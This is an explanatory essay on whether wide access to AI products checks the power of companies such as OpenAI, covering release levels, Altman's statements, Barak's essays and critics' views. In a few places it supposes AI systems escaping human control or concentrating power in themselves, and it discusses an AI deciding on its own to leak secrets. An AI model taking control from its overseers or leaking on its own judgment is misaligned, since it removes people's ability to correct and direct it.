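# Broad access to AI products as a check on the power of AI companies

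## What access to an AI model gives a user, and what stays with its maker

Access to an artificial intelligence model means being able to use it, through an app, through another company's software or by running one's own copy. Control of a model is the power to decide what it learns to do, who may use it, at what price, and when to change or withdraw it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers wide access as its answer to the fear that a few firms will become too powerful. Sam Altman (2026), its chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* that power will either be held by a handful of companies controlling superintelligence or be decentralised and held by people, and that OpenAI wants the second. In September, Altman named concentrated power as one of the two things most likely to derail AI progress, as Eric Revell reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*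 (2026). Critics reply that access does not give users control. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that Altman's alternative to concentration is a world of many users, not many competing suppliers, and that OpenAI could remain the central supplier.

### How a model reaches its users

Building a large AI model takes data and compute, meaning chips and data centres. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other examples. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples while software adjusts its weights to reduce its mistakes. The weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model and determine how it behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds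 of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer then rewards some kinds of answer and penalises others. Much of a model's manner, including what it refuses to do, comes from this stage.

Training an AI model produces a very large file of weights, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. The maker of a closed model keeps this file private, so the model runs only on servers that the maker operates or authorises. Users send their questions to those servers and receive answers. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, but the maker usually doesn't release the training data or code. Researchers who need to know exactly what they are studying ask for a little more than the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific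 Inference?* (2026) uses a definition that also requires the tokenizer (the part that cuts text into pieces the model can process), a full account of the model's design and enough code to run it.

Most people use AI models only through a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, filters, web search and links to other software. OpenAI can change any of these parts without changing the models' weights.

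### The levels of access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023), of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, sorted systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged release, access through a hosted interface, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Many later writers have relied on this scale. Staged release has more to do with timing than with depth of access. OpenAI, for instance, released its GPT-2 model in 2019 in four sizes over nine months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a seven-step version that drops staged release and gives fine-tuning through the maker its own step. Both scales stop once everything about a model is public. Neither includes the compute to train a successor, which a person with every published file could still lack.

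| Level | What the user can do | What the maker still decides | Can the maker revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Ask questions and set tasks inside the product | Which model answers, hidden instructions, filters, price, who gets an account | Yes |
| API | Build the model into other software | Which models are on sale, price, permitted uses, retirement dates | Yes, usually with notice |
| Fine-tuning through the maker | Adapt a model with examples of one's own | All of the above, and which models customers may adapt | Yes; the adapted model goes when its base model goes |
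| Downloaded weights | Run, study and modify a private copy | Licence terms; whether to release the next model | No |
| Training data and code | Examine what went into the model; repeat or change the training | Licence terms, if any; whether to release the next model | No |
| Compute to train a successor | Make a new model and choose its purpose | Nothing about the new model | No, though a cloud company can cut off rented chips |

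The chat app requires the least from users, who need no technical skill or special hardware and often pay nothing, but it leaves the maker in control of nearly everything. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, let users own what the model writes for them but forbid using it to develop competing models. OpenAI may close an account if it determines that the person broke its rules, that the law requires it, or that the person's use could harm someone. Appeals go to OpenAI's own support team. The company may raise subscription prices on 30 days' notice, and may discontinue the service if it gives notice and refunds what customers have prepaid.

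People using a chat app also can't tell exactly what they are using. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared chat products with the closest documented models on the API and found a gap in accuracy. The gap remained when the API model was given an approximation of the chat product's hidden instructions. The study could not check whether both used the same weights.

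An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to a model and receive answers for a fee. A shop can use one to run a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. The user is often a business with customers of its own, so a change by the maker also affects those customers. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement grants business customers "only a limited right to use the Services". If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI tells the customer, who has five business days to decide whether to leave.

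OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action, though it may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. For the retirement of OpenAI's main models, then, the warning by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues in *Beyond Release* (2025) that models behind an API can change without notice is too strong. GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, leaves the API on December 11, 2026, exactly six months after OpenAI announced the date. Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. The rest have time to move their software to a newer model, but no say in whether OpenAI keeps the old one.

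Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a purpose, such as drafting legal documents. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the customer supplies the examples and the maker keeps the adapted weights. This gives the customer some control over how the model behaves, but the maker can take it away. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on January 6, 2027 the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs. Models they have already adapted will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, among others. In an email quoted by Tessl, a software vendor, OpenAI said that newer models follow instructions so well that fewer customers need fine-tuning. That may well be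 right, but OpenAI made the decision, and customers who disagreed could not keep the models they had adapted.

A user who downloads a model's weights can keep sensitive data on local machines, adapt the model without asking anyone, and stay on the same version for as long as the hardware lasts. Sites that host models can take one down, which deters casual users, but copies already downloaded survive. The maker also can't fix a flaw for everyone at once, because nobody has to install the update. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in support of open weights from 25 companies and organisations including Meta and Microsoft, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". A licence may still forbid certain uses, as Meta's does for its Llama models, but the maker has to find violators and enforce it.

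Users also need suitable hardware to run a model they have permission to use. Solaiman and colleagues calculated what two of the best open-weight models of early 2025 required. Llama 3.1 405B needed at least $200,000 worth of chips in a compressed form and about $300,000 worth at its original precision, before the cost of servers. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth. Some smaller models ran on a personal computer, including versions that DeepSeek had made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). People without such hardware can rent it from a cloud company or use an open-weight model through somebody else's API, as most customers of a closed model do. But several unrelated companies can host the same open weights, so a customer who has a dispute with one host can use the same model through another.

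*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that people use "open source" both for models with downloadable weights and for models whose data and code are public too. The data and code matter to anyone who wants to know what a model learned from, or to train it differently. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, published the weights, data and code of its GPT-J model. BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, did the same for its BLOOM model, with some restrictions on use.

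Repeating such training at the scale of today's leading models takes compute, which published files don't provide. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), open code and open models still leave influence with the few organisations that have the chips. Distillation takes less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. But distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps followers catch up and cannot by itself carry them past the leader. OpenAI's terms also forbid it when the new model would compete with OpenAI's own.

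All these levels depend on the maker releasing the model. It may instead give the model only to selected customers, researchers or governments, or keep it entirely to itself, in which case, Solaiman observed, outsiders may not know that it exists. Outside evaluators sometimes get more access than paying customers do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels for them, from "black-box" testing, in which they can only question the model, to "white-box" access to its inner workings. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the usual release scales describe decisions a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators administer the levels instead. Without such a rule, the maker chooses the level of access.

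### Three kinds of company power

"Power" in this dispute covers several things, and access affects them unequally.

The most familiar kind of power is power over users and customers. A company that runs a closed model sets the price and the rules, and can change the product or shut people out. It also chooses the model's default values, which *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* treats as a form of power in itself. The company's judgement about what counts as a fair or harmful answer reaches everyone who uses the product. How much this power matters depends on how easily customers can leave. A person who uses a chatbot for recipes can switch in a minute, but a firm that has built its software around one model may need months. Downloaded weights limit this power directly, at least for those who can run them, although the default values stay in the copy until somebody trains them out.

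A company can also have power over the pace and direction of frontier development. A frontier model is among the most capable in existence at a given time, whether or not it has been released. The few firms that can afford to train one decide which abilities to pursue, how fast, and with how much testing. Solaiman's 2023 paper argued that their resources give them more influence over the direction of the whole field, even when they publish their systems, because the people and resources behind the work still serve the company's interests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives a more hopeful view, that open weights spread the capacity to "develop, govern, and benefit from AI". People can benefit even from a chat app. Open weights let many more people develop AI, if that means adapting an existing model, but they don't lower the cost of the compute needed to train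 a new frontier model. It is less clear that they spread the capacity to govern. Someone who downloads a model governs that copy, while the maker still decides what to train next. Competition from rivals who build on the released weights may, however, force the maker to change its plans.

The last kind of power comes from capabilities that nobody else has. In July 2025 an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a human gold medallist. Google DeepMind reached the same standard that month, so OpenAI had no monopoly, and solving olympiad problems gives a company little leverage anyway. But if only one company had a model that could break into computer networks or greatly speed up AI research, it could keep the model for its own use as long as it liked, and its customers' access to older products would do little to offset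 the advantage. Outsiders might not learn of the model for some time, since they know little about the systems that AI companies use internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Access starts to reduce this kind of power only when the company releases the model or a competitor matches it, so the length of that delay matters a great deal.

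## OpenAI's case: if everyone has the technology, no one can dominate with it

OpenAI's answer to the danger of one company holding abilities that nobody else has is to offer those abilities to everyone, cheaply, and in steps small enough for society to keep up. The company has never published this as a formal argument. Its documents and Altman's essays and interviews contain all the parts of one, though, and in their strongest form they fit together like this:

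1. Advanced AI gives power to those who have it, because they can produce, invent, persuade and organise far beyond what they could do unaided.
2. That power will end up either with a few companies, governments or individuals, or with people at large.
3. If a few hold it, everyone else depends on their goodwill, which is bad even when they mean well.
4. People who have capable AI can pursue their own aims, and can defend themselves against others who use AI to harm or dominate them.
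5. Therefore, making capable AI cheap and available to nearly everyone disperses power and protects people from domination.

Few people in this dispute doubt that AI confers power. Altman's essay *Three Observations* (2025) suggests that in a decade everyone on earth may be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. People can worry about relying on AI companies' goodwill without having a low opinion of anyone in the industry. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares living under a single organisation with powerful AI to being a slave with a benevolent master. The organisation might do a great deal of good, but "everyone else lives at their sufferance".

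The idea that people with AI can look after themselves is clearest where expertise used to cost money. Suppose a tenant is in a dispute with a landlord who has a lawyer. Once both can ask a capable model what the lease allows and have it draft a letter, the tenant gains more, because the landlord already had good advice. Altman and Pachocki (2026) give similar examples in *Built for broad benefit*, such as people using AI to navigate a medical bill, understand a legal decision or start a small business. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.) Across millions of such cases, a good deal of everyday power could shift towards people who had little.

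But the tenant gains because both sides can use roughly the same model. If the landlord had a far better one, the tenant might be better informed than before and still lose. Altman sometimes talks as if a general rise in ability were enough. In The Singju Post's *Transcript OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Interview on Tucker Carlson Show* (2025), he says he used to worry more that AI would concentrate power and now expects a broad "up leveling" of people. But billions of people could become more capable while a few pull further ahead. The argument therefore also requires that the AI most people can use stay close to the best that anybody has, a premise OpenAI rarely states.

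### From sharing research to selling access

OpenAI has made this argument since its founding, but it has changed its mind about what to share. When Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy interviewed Altman and Musk for the online magazine Backchannel. Musk said the best defence against the misuse of AI was to empower as many people as possible to have it, because then no small group could have superpowers. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single, vastly superior AI in the wrong hands. At that point OpenAI meant to share its research, so it encouraged its staff to publish their papers and code and promised to share any patents with the world.

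OpenAI's leaders soon narrowed the plan in private. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, emailed Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He thought it was fine not to share the science, though openness helped with recruitment for the time being. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 in response to a lawsuit from Musk.

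OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was a first public step in that direction. The company held back the largest version because it feared people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, then released its weights after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In *Our principles*, Altman calls the worry misplaced in retrospect, but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

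In June 2020, with GPT-3, OpenAI stopped giving away the weights of its main models and began selling access through an API. It said that the revenue would pay for research, that few outsiders had the hardware to run such a large model, and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse, since OpenAI could cut off people's access.

Altman also had commercial reasons for sharing. In October 2022 he emailed the company's board that he wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before OpenAI's rival Stability or someone else did. He expected the release to deter rivals from putting out comparable models and make it hard for newcomers to raise money. The email came to light in the Musk v. Altman lawsuit, and the programmer Simon Willison posted it on a blog in July 2026. It shows Altman understood that giving a model away can both spread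 its use and reduce competition, though one email doesn't show that the public argument for sharing is insincere.

In 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, using AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The post says "democratized access" will lead to "decentralized power", along with better research and a wider range of people contributing ideas, but it doesn't explain how. It mentions both the API and open-sourcing as ways of promoting use, as if they were much the same for this purpose.

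In that post, however, OpenAI also described limits on itself, so access was one protection among several. Shareholders could earn only a capped return, and the nonprofit that governed the company could override its commercial interests. OpenAI said that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for training. OpenAI removed the cap on returns when it restructured in 2025, although its nonprofit still appoints the company's board. Broad access matters more as a check on the company's power when fewer of these limits remain.

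Altman moved partway back towards openness in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted him as saying that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, and that it would probably need to give people more control over the technology. That August the company released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but kept its strongest models closed. In September Altman suggested on his blog that people might eventually regard access to AI as a human right.

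OpenAI has drawn much the same conclusion from sharing research as from selling access, but only sharing research creates rivals, because it helps other people build AI systems. Selling access through an API creates customers. Both groups may gain abilities they lacked, but dissatisfied customers can switch only if a rival exists.

### How iterative deployment works

The cycle begins when OpenAI releases a model weaker than the ones it expects to build later. It watches how people use the model, including in ways its testers never thought of, and fixes what goes wrong by retraining the model, changing the filters around it or rewriting the rules for users. Meanwhile, society adjusts as schools rethink their exams, firms try out the tool, and legislators see what they might have to regulate. OpenAI then releases a stronger model and repeats the process.

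Sora, a video app that OpenAI launched in September 2025, went through the early part of the cycle quickly. People used it to make videos of characters that belonged to other companies. Within days, Altman announced plans to give rightsholders more control and to try sharing revenue with those who wanted their characters in users' videos. He told users to expect "a very high rate of change", admitted there would be missteps, and said OpenAI would experiment in Sora before applying the results to its other products. In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building*, an interview from the same period, he argued that society and technology have to evolve together, so a company can't work in private for years and then present a finished product.

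*Planning for AGI and beyond* observes that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without experience of real use. Early mistakes with weak models do less harm, and people can learn from them. If a developer kept everything secret until it had an enormously powerful system, the world might get only one chance to handle it correctly. OpenAI presents gradual release mainly as a safety policy, but it also bears on concentrated power. Each release gives people outside OpenAI an ability that only its staff had before. Voters and officials can also judge a model by using it themselves instead of relying on the company's description.

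The cycle depends on people having time to adjust, and Altman has found that they adjust more slowly than he expected. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he said he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 arrived in 2023. Businesses first needed new software, compliance processes, budgets and job descriptions. Altman welcomes the delay because it makes the transition "smoother and slower". The delay also means many institutions are still adapting to one model when OpenAI releases the next, and they may fall further behind. Altman and Pachocki expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, and they believe that within a few years the pace of progress will depend largely on AI doing AI research.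 Partly for this reason, they want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary.

GPT-2 is also weaker evidence for the policy than Altman suggests. OpenAI released a model that turned out to be fairly harmless and learned that its fears had been excessive, which is little evidence that the same cycle would catch a dangerous model in time. Learning from mistakes works when the mistakes are small and reversible, and some of the harms Altman describes are neither. *Our principles* raises the possibility that extremely capable models could make it easier to create a new pathogen. Society would need defences before such a model became available, because watching what users did with it would come too late. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem in 2023, when it wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the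 balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

### Altman's case in 2026

In a keynote at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman warned that centralising AI in one company or country could lead to ruin. In April, after someone threw an incendiary device at his house, he wrote a blog post comparing the contest over AGI to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which lets its bearer dominate others and corrupts nearly everyone who touches it. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reports that the ring stood for "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not for AGI itself. Altman's solution was to share the technology broadly, through individual empowerment and democratic institutions, with OpenAI as one voice among others. The article questioned why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder if the aim was to democratise the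 technology.

*Our principles* followed on April 26. Besides presenting the choice between a handful of companies and the public, it explains OpenAI's spending. Altman concedes that buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue looks weird, but says the company does it to bring down costs and put AI with a lot of computing power into everyone's hands. On this view, the vast data centres that make OpenAI hard to compete with will also make its products cheap. Both effects are real, but cheaper products don't cancel out OpenAI's advantage over competitors.

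The plan that Altman and Pachocki published on June 8 goes further than promising access. They want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", and they describe a future in which many people, companies, communities and countries can "build, benefit, and hold power". Their model is electricity, which lit American homes, pumped water, refrigerated food, and let people do things that nobody had planned for. This is a good analogy for how a general technology improves ordinary life, but it is less reassuring about power over the supplier. American households gained a say over power companies through ownership and law, rather than by using electricity. Most farms got electricity only after 1935, when the federal government began lending money to cooperatives that the customers owned, and public commissions regulated what private utilities could charge.

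Altman also makes a geopolitical version of the argument. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a choice between the United States and its allies building AI and spreading its benefits, and authoritarian governments using it to cement their power. Altman set this out most fully in a 2024 article for the Washington Post. This version fits awkwardly with the idea that no one should be able to dominate with AI, because it asks one group of countries to stay ahead. The two views can be reconciled by arguing that democracies are more likely to share the technology, but then the protection comes from their institutions at least as much as from the number of people with access.

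Over the summer Altman added that fear of AI may itself concentrate control. He told Senra that some people are so worried about AI escaping human control that they feel they must protect the world, and conclude that "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Frightened people might then hand the technology to a few guardians, who would end up with the power that everyone ought to fear. According to The New World's *Rats in a sack*, he also used the interview to accuse some people in the field of offering the public cures and cheap goods in exchange for its autonomy, and summed up their message as a letter to "dear peasants". Both outlets thought he meant Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

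The mechanism is plausible, since governments have often gained powers in an emergency and kept them afterwards. It gives people a reason to look carefully at who benefits from a safety measure, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. Altman evidently thinks it is. In TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, from November, he names two ways AI could go really wrong. People could cede control of the future to AI systems and be unable to recover it, or a single person, company or country could become far too powerful. A policy that reduces one of these risks may increase the other.

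Altman has at times put the point much more strongly. In July, Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* reported his view that humanity has suffered long-term harm every time it gave up freedom for security. That is far too sweeping. Few people think that licensing pilots or restricting who can buy explosives has done lasting damage. His view is also hard to reconcile with *Our principles*, where Altman says he could imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to trade some empowerment for more resilience.

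Altman acknowledges that wide access also has downsides. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, quotes him as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. Later that month, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, he admitted that the industry had done a poor job of explaining why the downsides were worth it. People hear that AI may cure cancer someday, he said, but also that they will have no job and no control over their future. Dispersing power is partly an answer to that complaint, since people who bear the technology's risks should at least be able to use it for their own ends.

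### Access and democratic decisions

OpenAI does not claim that access alone is enough. The first principle in *Our principles* is that everyone should have access to AI and that society must settle the key decisions about it through democratic processes, not leave them to AI labs. Altman and Pachocki also mention public oversight and open ecosystems alongside access. Critics can fairly question how much weight OpenAI puts on each part.

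OpenAI has been specific about access. It offers a free version of ChatGPT, spends heavily on infrastructure and reports on who uses its products. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) says that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it, and that as many are women as men. The company has been vaguer about democratic decision-making. *Our principles* doesn't name a decision that OpenAI would hand over, or a body that would make it.

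The policy agenda does better, because it supports real constraints and asks for some of them to be compulsory. OpenAI backs California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which cover transparency, safety incident reporting, whistleblower protection and developer accountability. It also wants Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models. But it wants the eventual federal rules to override state laws on the same risks. And although the agenda opens with a promise to resist the consolidation of power, none of its priorities concerns competition between AI companies or who owns them. OpenAI says the list isn't exhaustive.

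Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* praised OpenAI's April blog post for its commitment to working within the democratic process, but pointed out that the company had fought attempts to regulate AI. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. Before it came to support SB 53, it sent a sheriff's deputy to serve a subpoena at the home of a nonprofit advocate of the bill. A company may oppose a particular bill and still believe in democratic control. But OpenAI's argument requires people to have both access to AI and a say in what the company builds, and it has put far more effort into giving them access.

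### Boaz Barak's checks and balances

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, made a fuller case for wide distribution in two essays in July 2026. He says in both that the opinions are his own, not OpenAI's or Harvard's, though he wrote one of them, *All Watched Over*, after a discussion with Altman.

That essay begins by explaining why technology may not disperse power by itself. In the 1970s, Californian hobbyists who disliked the big mainframes of companies such as IBM wanted small, cheap machines, and the personal computer gave them that. AI is moving in the opposite direction. Better models take more compute, data and electricity, so the data centres keep getting larger. Barak worries that the "default path" could be for power to concentrate in a few organisations or in the AI itself. He also regrets that the United States is behind on open-weight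 models and that closed ones face growing restrictions. He argues that people can still choose a different outcome, but only if they make and deploy AI in ways that distribute power.

Barak draws on the American system of checks and balances. He credits that system, rather than the virtue of presidents, with the country's survival over 250 years, and concludes that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a safety-conscious lab or a well-behaved AI. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he explains what could go wrong without such checks. A government that wants to persecute its opponents needs officials to carry out its orders, and some of them will leak, object or resign. AI systems doing the same work might do none of these things. Courts and legislatures have also been slower than the executive to adapt to AI, making it harder for them to step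 in.

One possible remedy is to train AI to refuse to take part in a power grab. Barak approves of this intention, which he finds in the document that sets out the character of Anthropic's Claude models, but he expects it to fail as a safeguard. A model working on a classified system has little information about outside events and may be unable to tell a coup from routine business. He also doesn't want an AI that decides when to leak secrets. He would rather give strong models to overseers, journalists and ordinary citizens. An AI monitor can read huge numbers of documents in which officials might otherwise hide wrongdoing. Its operators can also erase its memory afterwards, so it could examine far more classified material than any human inspector.

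This improves on the simpler version of OpenAI's argument because it connects access to institutions that already have power. Unlike a citizen with a chatbot, a legislative committee can compel a company or a ministry to hand over documents, and with a good model it can read all of them. But the model helps only if the committee has the legal right to see the documents and the company supplying the model doesn't control what the committee can find. Barak writes mostly about overseeing governments. He lists more transparency about how labs use AI internally among the measures that spread power, but he says much less about how a legislature would investigate the company whose model it was using.

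Barak is more willing than Altman to admit that distribution can do harm. He describes a trade-off between control and distribution, in which a measure against one disaster can make another more likely, and rejects both extremes. He accepts restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because it makes bugs cheaper to fix and gives a hospital or small business the equivalent of a full-time security team. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees limits on what models will answer as a way to gain time for better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting new viruses early.

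He also suggests that good actors can keep the upper hand if they have more compute than bad ones. That may be true, but if the good actors are a few large companies, the public would depend on them for protection from criminals. He warns in the same essay that unequal compute could turn into unequal political power.

Barak defends iterative deployment on similar grounds. He is glad that nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, and that governments and AI labs did not keep advanced AI to themselves. In one disaster he imagines, the US government panics after job losses and a terrorist attack that involves AI, and bars new models from general release. The best models then serve only national security and the labs' own research. Rumours about their powers spread, China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. Barak makes clear that this is only a story,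 but in it the public and the rival government grow afraid because they no longer know what the leading models can do.

Barak answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that the riskiest uses of a model are training its successor and working for the military. A lab that trusts a model with those jobs, he says, should be able to build safeguards good enough for the public. He adds that monitoring can deter misuse better than refusals, since a North Korean intelligence officer loses little if a model refuses a request but has much to fear from being detected. He grants that a model open to a billion users faces different attacks from one inside a lab, but points out that failures inside a lab are easier to miss. That is a good reason not to assume a model is safe because it stays inside the company, but it doesn't settle how long the company should test the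 model before releasing it to a billion users.

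## The critics' case: use spreads while control stays with the company

Suppose OpenAI released every model as soon as it was ready, at a price nearly everyone could pay. Its customers would still have no vote on what it trained next, which contracts it signed or what its models refused to do. Critics of the broad-access argument start from this gap between using a technology and making decisions about it. Put as an argument, their objection goes roughly like this:

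1. A check on a powerful party has to let someone else refuse what it wants, replace it, or overrule it.
2. A customer account lets its holder use a product on terms that the company sets.
3. The holder can't overrule the company, replace its leaders, or refuse its decisions on anyone else's behalf.
4. So handing out accounts doesn't check the company's power, and may add to it if people come to depend on them.

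Democratic governments face all of these checks. A parliament can refuse to fund a war, voters can replace the ministers who started it, and a court can overrule them. An OpenAI customer who objects to one of the company's contracts can cancel their subscription. This is a limited form of refusal, and OpenAI would have to notice if enough people did it, so step 3 is weaker than it looks. But the contract stays in place, and the customer loses a useful tool.

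Critics argue that customers come to depend on an AI product as they get used to it and leaving becomes more expensive. A school that uses ChatGPT for the occasional worksheet can easily stop. Five years later, it may have trained its staff on the product, stored its lesson plans there and stopped employing the people who used to do the work. OpenAI's decisions matter more to the school each year, even though it benefits from the product throughout.

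The AI Now Institute, a research group that has long criticised the big technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. The institute also doubted that AI works very well, which now looks mistaken. But its argument about power doesn't rely on that doubt, because people depend more on a tool that works.

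Critics also doubt that access does as much for users as Altman expects. He wrote in 2025 that everyone should have "unlimited genius" to direct as they like. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* replied that ideas often meet resistance in political and economic institutions, so inequalities can persist even when nearly everyone has access to great intellectual capacity. For example, a farmer with a perfect irrigation plan still needs land, money and permits.

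### Four meanings of democratisation

Companies often describe wide access as "democratising" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people use the phrase for four different goals:

- Democratising use means making AI easier for a wide range of people to use.
- Democratising development means helping more people design and build it, for example by sharing models, lending compute or organising volunteers.
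- Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns. Governments could do this through taxes. A company could also sign a "windfall clause", which would bind it to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded something like 1% of the world's economic output.
- Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects some influence over how anyone uses, develops and shares it.

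These goals can conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Relatively few people, mostly pharmaceutical researchers, would gain much from using it themselves, and someone could use it to find new toxins. A society might sensibly let a few laboratories run the tool and then make the medicines available to everyone. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence over the other goals, because wider access is only democratic if the people it affects would choose it. They suggest that companies that simply mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" instead.

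That ordering is debatable, because a majority might vote to keep a useful model from an unpopular minority, and few people think their freedom to read and write should depend on a vote. But this is an argument for giving users legal rights, which a customer account doesn't provide either.

Sorted in this way, the five principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 have more to do with use than with anything else.

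| OpenAI's principle | What it promises | Kind of democratisation | Who decides how far it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratization | Access for everyone; democratic processes for key decisions | Use and governance | Left open |
| Empowerment | Useful products, with wide latitude for users | Use | OpenAI |
| Universal prosperity | Cheap AI with a lot of compute behind it; perhaps new economic models | Use, and profits if governments act | OpenAI for the products, governments for the sharing |
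| Resilience | Work with governments, other companies and society on new risks | Governance, mostly through institutions | OpenAI and those it works with |
| Adaptability | Openness about changes to the principles | None | OpenAI |

None of the five promises to help outsiders build AI of their own, though OpenAI's open-weight models do that to some extent.

Altman leaves the main step on profits to governments. OpenAI had been more concrete earlier that month, when *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Paul Nemitz, a former senior official at the European Commission, objected in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (2026) that OpenAI wanted governments and AI companies to work out together how to pay for the fund, when it could have proposed a compulsory contribution.

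Adaptability is the furthest of the five principles from democratic governance, since it concerns OpenAI's freedom to revise the others. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the new principles with OpenAI's 2018 charter. In the charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The 2026 principles omit this promise. OpenAI may have good reasons for leaving it out, but using ChatGPT gave hundreds of millions of people no part in the decision.

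The principle of democratization combines two promises that may conflict. Platformer cites a survey in which most voters said AI is advancing too quickly. If voters turned that opinion into law, they might delay the next model or limit who could use it. Altman doesn't explain which promise would then take priority.

OpenAI has sought the public's views. In 2023 it paid ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic input. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, and made some changes in response. It also invited comments on its policy paper, saying that others could choose among its ideas "through the democratic process". By June it had closed the inbox, after receiving more than 400 responses.

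Seger and colleagues point out that consultations like this attract people who already care about the subject, so the results are weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks. They see more promise in assemblies whose members are chosen by lot to represent the population and who hear from experts before deciding. Meta has run such a process on a nearly global scale. But even a perfectly representative assembly only advises a company unless the company or a legislature has made the assembly's conclusions binding.

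### Many users, few suppliers

A world with one AI company and eight billion customers would satisfy OpenAI's goal of putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". The Decoder observed that OpenAI's principles let the company call itself a vehicle for decentralisation, and it could still do so in that world.

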